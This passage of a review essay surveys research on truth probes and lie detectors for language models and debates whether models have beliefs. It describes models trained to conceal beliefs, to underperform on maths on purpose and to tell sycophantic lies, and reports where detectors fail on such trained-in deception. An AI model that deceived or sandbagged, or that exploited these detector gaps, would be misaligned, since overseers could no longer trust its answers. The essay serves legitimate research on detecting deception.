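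This fits the idea that a model first represents which words belong together and only later computes whether the whole sentence is true. It fits the original failure less well, because Levinstein and Herrmann saw the inversion in the last layers of LLaMA 30b, and on this account it should have disappeared well before then.

Their probes were also neural networks, so results for linear probes don't carry over directly. Like a linear probe, a network trained only on affirmative sentences has trouble telling t_G from t_P, but its output on negations is harder to predict. The older model, the harder statements and the use of the last word instead of the full stop may all have contributed to the failure. None of these three replies tested LLaMA 30b, so they haven't established that using the wrong layer caused this failure, though it is a plausible defence of truth probes in general.

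Poulis and colleagues also found limits unrelated to negation. One of their tasks used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these statements reached an AUROC of .82 on new examples, but one trained on lists of two cities scored only .57 on the lists of five. In arithmetic, at layer 25, a probe trained on sums with one operation scored .96 on simple facts, but a probe trained on sums with two operations scored below .65 on sums with three.

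It's hard to know how much this counts against a general truth signal, because Poulis and colleagues didn't compare the probes with the models' own answers. If a model hasn't computed how many of the cities are in Germany, it has no belief about the statement for a probe to find.

The effect of the prompt is harder to reconcile with a general truth signal. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact and "Answer:" after it produced a truth direction almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. So a truth direction found while the model reads a sentence may not be the one that matters when the model judges whether the sentence is true.

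### General and narrow truth directions

Results on wider transfer are mixed. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained probes on more than 40 datasets and found that they transferred much better than probes trained on a single dataset. They took this as support for the hypothesis that a universal truth direction exists. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, studied probes that separate a model's correct answers from its wrong ones. They found that the directions differed from task to task, and that mixing probes and tasks didn't overcome these differences.

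In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that both can be right, because a model contains some truth directions that work in almost every domain and others that work in only one. A probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of both kinds, so its failure elsewhere doesn't show that the model has no general direction.

They tested this on Llama-3.3-70B with definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. Probes trained on any one of these worked well on the others, but mostly failed (AUROC of about .55) on sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its earlier answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the datasets did well on all of them, including sycophancy.

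Ying and colleagues looked for both general and domain-specific directions by training a probe on all the domains, removing its direction from the activations, and repeating the process. The first direction was between 85% and 100% accurate, depending on the domain. After removing several general directions, they still found others that were accurate in one domain and close to chance in the rest.

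So a general direction exists in the sense that one linear probe can sort all these datasets. But the joint probe had seen examples of every kind of lie on which it was tested, and Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds may still evade broadly trained detectors. It is also unclear whether the model uses the general direction. When they steered Llama-3.1-8B along the narrow directions, its preference for correct over incorrect answers usually rose slightly, but steering along the general direction slightly lowered it. They suggest that the general direction may only be a sum of narrower ones that the model actually uses. In that case, the direction Marks and Tegmark derived from statements about cities might have worked on statements about Spanish words because both are simple facts.

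Training a model to be a chatbot may make sycophantic lies harder for probes to detect. Probes trained on the other domains detected these lies with an AUROC of .74 in the base version of the 70B model and .62 in the chat version.

### From a truth signal to a lie detector

Even a perfect truth probe would miss deception that uses no false statements. Tom-Felix Berger tested this in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, using 97 questions that each had an honest, a false and a misleading answer. For example, one question asks what a hippopotamus eats, and its misleading answer is that most African predators hunt antelope and zebras. Across three models, truth probes trained on plain statements flagged 79% to 84% of the false answers but only 47% to 57% of the misleading ones.

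The same probes flagged 18% to 28% of the honest answers. A probe that tracked only falsehood should treat honest and misleading answers alike, because neither kind is false. These probes were therefore probably responding to something else as well. Probes trained and tested on questions with answers caught more of the misleading answers, between 64% and 82%, and flagged fewer honest ones. They are more useful for catching deception, but it is less clear that they track truth.

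*Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) reports that probes trained on statements or short conversations transferred very poorly to longer conversations in which the lie came before the end. Adding a fixed closing sentence that asked the model to think about truth and lies improved transfer considerably.

*Did you lie*, by Alan Cooney, David Africa and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, is the most direct test so far. In the paper, published in June 2026, they first told 31 open-weight models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, to lie about facts the models had answered correctly under a neutral prompt. All four of their detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations between .41 and .71. This gives some support to the view that the early failures came from testing small models.

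They then trained 13 models to hide something. Some treated the user as a woman, or as a man, but denied knowing the user's gender. Others deliberately did badly on maths questions in English. Cooney and colleagues looked for the hidden belief in the reasoning the models wrote before answering. For the gender and maths models, they also checked whether the belief affected behaviour on new tasks, such as translating a sentence into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender.

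The table gives median results for three of the detectors on the same underlying models. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest replies, so random guessing scores .5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained-in lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the reply itself | .85 | .52 | .91 | .75 |
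| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | .81 | .65 | .87 | .75 |
| Classifier on answers to unrelated questions | .85 | .50 | .93 | .62 |

All three probes were trained on examples of honest and deceptive behaviour, so none is a plain truth probe. Part of the drop also comes from the threshold, which was set on ordinary conversations and was wrong for these models. The first probe still ranked most lies above most honest replies.

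Training can't explain the whole drop either. When Cooney and colleagues produced the gender behaviour with a prompt instead of training, the first and third detectors still did badly, so the kind of lie seems to have been the problem for them. The "did you lie?" probe did well on the prompted version, at .85, which suggests that training caused its drop.

The fourth detector was another language model that read the written reasoning as well as the reply. It reached .82 on the trained-in lies. Cooney and colleagues caution that this score is partly an artefact, because they kept only cases in which the hidden belief was visible in the reasoning. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well the detector would work on a model that doesn't write its beliefs down.

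In work for Anthropic, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3 models, rather than fitting a probe, to classify replies as lies or not (*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, 2026). AUROC rose from .60 to .95 on the kinds of lie included in the training. On other kinds it stayed between .70 and .75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Training transferred better between lies that were similar on the surface. For example, training on one sort of claimed inability helped with another, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play.

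This is evidence against one way of training detectors, and Hopkins and colleagues say methods based on activations might do better. Asking a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, gave an AUROC of .98 to .99 on their data, so a detector's failure to transfer doesn't mean the information is missing.

Both teams had trouble establishing which model responses were lies. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their labels, about a quarter of the labels changed. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and for most families found little evidence that the models believed anything different from what they said. They acknowledge that showing a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, so they could only test detectors on lies that some method could already catch.

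## Whether a language model has beliefs to detect

A lie detector has nothing to detect unless the model has beliefs. Some critics deny that language models have any, and if they are right, better probes won't help.

### The case against belief

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues (2021) made the best-known version of this argument in a paper that called language models "stochastic parrots". When people talk, they intend to communicate something and draw on a picture of the world and of their listener's state of mind. In the passage that Levinstein and Herrmann quote, Bender and colleagues argue that a language model can do none of this, because its training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". In their view, it strings words together according to how they tend to combine, without reference to what they mean.

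Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London makes a more detailed case in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). He separates the model itself, which only outputs probabilities for the next token, from the chatbot built around it. A model continues "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", and "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire". The first answer is true of the real world and the second only of a novel, but the model produces both by finding likely next words. Shanahan concludes that the model has no notion of truth. It may contain knowledge in the way an encyclopedia does, without believing any of it.

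Shanahan argues that a whole chatbot is at least the right kind of thing to have beliefs, but that a simple one still has none. Beliefs about the world, he says, require an ability to update them on evidence from that world, and a simple chatbot can't check anything. He considers the reply that training might produce internal mechanisms that deserve the name "belief", but answers that the mechanisms a model uses to predict words "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth".

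Some readers took this to mean that a model can't have beliefs because it is just a text predictor. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, rejects that reading and says he was claiming something about when the word "belief" is appropriate. The word fits best when someone wonders whether a pot is full of water, goes to look, and reports back. It suits a bare model badly, a chatbot somewhat better, and a system that processes images, retrieves web pages, runs code or controls a robot better still. Models that browse the web and run code already go well beyond the simple chatbot of the 2022 paper.

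### Truth as a means to prediction

Levinstein and Herrmann reply that the sceptics confuse what a system is for with how it works. An investor may care only about profit, but she still needs beliefs about how firms will perform. Similarly, a model's only goal may be to predict tokens, but tracking the truth may be a good way to do that.

This is a good answer to the claim that a text predictor's mechanisms can't be sensitive to truth. It doesn't show that any model's mechanisms are sensitive to truth, and Levinstein and Herrmann don't say it does. They cite work on evolution in which misperceiving the payoffs of an interaction is an advantage, and other cases in which an organism does better by not learning from its environment at all. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether accurate beliefs help a model predict text.

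Levinstein and Herrmann also leave open whether language models have anything like a model of the world. Someone who predicts a series of coin tosses may do it by estimating the coin's bias, which nobody observes directly. They suggest finding out which hidden variables of this kind a language model uses, and whether any of them can be true or false.

In the journal version, Levinstein and Herrmann also respond to Shanahan's point about updating. They doubt that having beliefs requires an ability to update them, but say that models could do so anyway. Training changes a model's weights, and a model with fixed weights can still use new information in its prompt, though the effect doesn't outlast the conversation. I think this only partly answers Shanahan, who asked for updating in response to evidence from the world. A prompt can contain such evidence, such as the output of a program the model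 has just run, but then the whole system is doing the updating, and Shanahan already allowed that whole systems might have beliefs.

Another objection is that even if models track truth as a means to prediction, this isn't enough for them to have beliefs. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that belief differs from other ways of representing the world because a false belief is defective. If you aren't the head chef of a French restaurant, it is a mistake to believe that you are, but not to imagine it. A model that has only learned to predict text has internal states whose function is to improve its predictions. If a simpler but false picture of the world predicted the text better, the states representing it would serve that function and so wouldn't be defective. On this account, the model's states aren't beliefs, even when they are accurate.

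Hofweber and colleagues think further training can change this. Human raters can reward a model for being truthful, and being true may then become part of the function of its internal states. Giving the model a camera or training it on text chosen for its truth might have the same effect. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that raters can reward only what the raters themselves believe to be true, which is the difficulty behind the human simulator.

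Most chatbots have had further training of this kind, so the objection doesn't apply to them. It does apply to LLaMA 30b, the model Levinstein and Herrmann used in their experiments, because it was trained only to predict text. If Hofweber and colleagues are right, that model had no beliefs for the probes to detect.

But their argument may also imply that human beliefs don't have truth as their standard. Evolution selected human brains for reproduction, and a false belief that helped someone reproduce would also have served that end. If human beliefs still have truth as their standard, perhaps because they usually helped by being true, it isn't obvious why a text predictor's states couldn't have it for the same reason. Hofweber and colleagues themselves say it is unclear exactly what gives a state this standard.

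### A model that learns truth in order to predict

Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model is the most direct evidence that predicting text can lead a model to separate true from false. They start from the observation that false statements tend to occur together. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the earth is flat. In a collection of news articles, annotators marked about 2% of the events as certainly false, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict.

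Each training example for the toy model had two subjects, each followed by an attribute, as in "The capital city of France, Paris; Churchill's nationality, British". In 99% of the examples both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. A model that notices that the first attribute is wrong should stop relying on its memory when it predicts the second. If ρ is the share of true examples and there are very many possible attributes, noticing this reduces the average loss on the second attribute by

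H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits.

The saving is one bit when half the examples are true, but only about .08 bits when 99% are.

The model's activations still came to separate true from false examples linearly. The model first memorised the correct attributes, within about 1,000 batches of training, and at that stage it predicted them confidently even in false examples. The linear separation appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches. At roughly the same time, the model became less confident about the second attribute whenever the first was wrong.

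Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how this happens in a simplified version of the model. The model combines the attribute it has stored for a subject with the one given in the text. If the two match, they partly cancel, leaving a vector of smaller magnitude. The next step rescales every vector to the same magnitude, which amplifies whatever else a small vector contains, including the prediction of the next attribute. The model therefore predicts that attribute more confidently after a true statement.

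The behavior of a real model, Llama 3 8B, fits this account. When a factual sentence followed two false sentences, the model gave the correct answer about 4.5 times less probability than when it followed two true ones. Adding a truth direction to the model's activations tended to raise that probability again.

Nothing in the toy model's training rewarded truth for its own sake, so the result supports the idea that a model might track truth as a means to an end. But "true" here means only the attribute that the training data usually gives for a subject. If most of the data repeated a misconception, the same process would mark the misconception as true. Shanahan could accept the result and say that the model tracks what people usually write. Ravfogel and colleagues call the toy model a proof of concept and don't expect real models to use exactly the same mechanism.

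### When a probe's output counts as a belief

Even a probe that is always right may not be reading beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. When the uncle says that a share will rise, the forecaster predicts a fall. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, because he buys shares based on his own predictions. A supervised probe is like the forecaster, because it is trained to match the labels regardless of what the model itself does with the information.

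To rule out such cases, they use three conditions that Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023 for when a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to do its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. The uncle example meets the first condition but not the second. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts something close to the first two conditions but argues that the third isn't needed to identify a representation.

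In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, a follow-up in *Minds and Machines*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) replace these with four criteria, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. The table applies them to the direction that Marks and Tegmark derived from statements about cities and the negations of those statements.

| Criterion | What it requires | Marks and Tegmark's direction |
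|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right where the model should know the answer | Good on simple facts |
| Coherence | It respects logic and gives the same result when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't | Handles "not"; "and" and "or" may need later layers |
| Uniformity | One way of reading it works across subjects | Carries over from cities to Spanish words, but other statements and prompts give different directions |
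| Use | The model relies on it to produce its output | Moving activations along it changes true/false answers on one task |

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because true beliefs should help explain why models perform so well. They compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where you would start by assuming that she is right about whether it is raining, not about monetary policy. They considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable, since a model trained on misleading text could be reasonable and wrong, but decided that reasonableness is too hard to test.

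Unlike accuracy, coherence is something people can test without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model shouldn't believe both that it is and that it isn't. Neither criterion is enough alone. Azaria and Mitchell's probes relied on accuracy and CCS relied on coherence, and both failed on negation.

A researcher can test whether a model uses a supposed belief by changing it and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If the researcher moves its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, the model should recommend something else, such as a newspaper. The test is harder to apply in general, because what a model does with a belief depends on its aims. An honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from true beliefs but would produce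 different answers.

Uniformity seems the most open to objection. A model could store the truth about cities in one way and the truth about numbers in another, and use both to decide what to write. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, and they describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement. It therefore has more to do with whether people can read a model's beliefs than with whether the model has any. Uniformity still matters for lie detection, because people need a probe to work on subjects where they can't supply labels.

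Researchers can also measure belief without looking at activations. Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence in a claim as the probability that it says yes when asked, divided by the probability that it says either yes or no. If the probability of "yes" is .6 and of "no" is .2, the credence is .75. They note that this won't work for a model that has learned to lie. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model's various outputs fit a single underlying set of beliefs, and concludes that attributing beliefs to models can be a useful abstraction. It adds that a sceptic could accept all its results and still deny that models believe anything.

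### Whose beliefs a probe reads

A chatbot playing a medieval physician may recommend bleeding a patient who has a fever. A probe might then detect either the physician's opinion or what the model would say outside that role. In the "Alice" experiment, including someone's opinion in the prompt was enough to make unsupervised probes inaccurate.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested language models, mainly Llama 3.3 70B, role-playing 15 historical characters, including Darwin. They used truth probes to score claims that are false by modern standards, some of which the character would have accepted and some of which the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, likely believed that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light. On their scale, 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 is the average score of true ones.

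Fine-tuning the model on 300 answers in character made it play the part convincingly, but raised the probe's score for the character's false beliefs by only .05. Prompting the model to play the character also changed the probe scores little. The fine-tuned model gave up the false beliefs easily. When Sturgeon and colleagues put a false claim in the model's own turn and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," it stood by the claim 14% of the time.

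More intensive character training had a larger effect. The model now defended the character's false beliefs 62% of the time, and their probe scores rose by .20 relative to false claims the character would have rejected. The largest shift came from "emergent misalignment", in which narrow training, such as on bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave much more widely. It raised the probe score by .28 for claims that denied or endorsed historical atrocities.

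Ordinary role-play seems to change what a model says much more than what it represents as true, while some kinds of training change both. But this conclusion depends on the probe still working in a chat. Sturgeon and colleagues trained theirs on plain statements, and on Llama it was no better than chance at layers 24 to 30 once the statements appeared in chat format. At layer 56, which they used for their main results, it had an AUROC of .92. They also wrote the test claims in advance, so the probes weren't applied to falsehoods that the model had produced by itself.

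Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, did use the models' own answers. They asked three models 1,486 questions, and each model answered once as a helpful assistant and once as a character such as a flat-earther, a wizard or a medieval physician, giving 8,916 responses in total. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the model's "default belief", meaning what the helpful assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. A model that plays a flat-earther therefore counts as lying even if it is only doing what the user asked. Von Klinski and colleagues chose this definition for safety reasons, because the user sees the same falsehood either way.

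They tested eight existing probes and a new one. At first, every true answer followed the assistant's prompt and every false one followed a character's prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. To address this, they also tested the probes with both answers after the character's prompt. A further test paired a true answer that disobeyed the prompt with a false one that obeyed it. For example, the prompt required an answer in square brackets to "What is 7+6?", and the probe had to rank "(13)" above "[11]".

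The table gives AUROC for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Probe | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against a character's private belief | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on plain true and false statements | .628 | .607 | .621 | .070 |
| Same statements in chat format | .899 | .885 | .791 | .105 |
| "Did you lie?" | .901 | .328 | .993 | .141 |
| Trained on paired honest and dishonest replies | .906 | .901 | 1.000 | .032 |
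| New probe | .980 | .976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On Llama, the "did you lie?" probe failed when both answers followed the character's prompt. The other two tests suggest that it was tracking obedience to instructions rather than the character's beliefs. It almost always ranked the truth above a character's private belief, but it usually ranked a false answer that followed instructions above a true one that didn't, and staying in character is also a way of following instructions. Obedience can't be the whole explanation, because on Gemma 4 31B the same probe was almost perfect on the obedience test and still scored only .171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

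The new probe was trained on simple facts, their negations, and questions where the prompt required the wrong answer. Those questions trained it to ignore obedience, so its perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising. Its score of .976 on the role-played characters is more impressive, because its training included no role-play.

It is still unclear whether the new probe reads the model's default belief. Von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question that the assistant got wrong, so in their data the default belief is always true. To distinguish a probe for default belief from a probe for truth, they would need questions on which the assistant is consistently mistaken.
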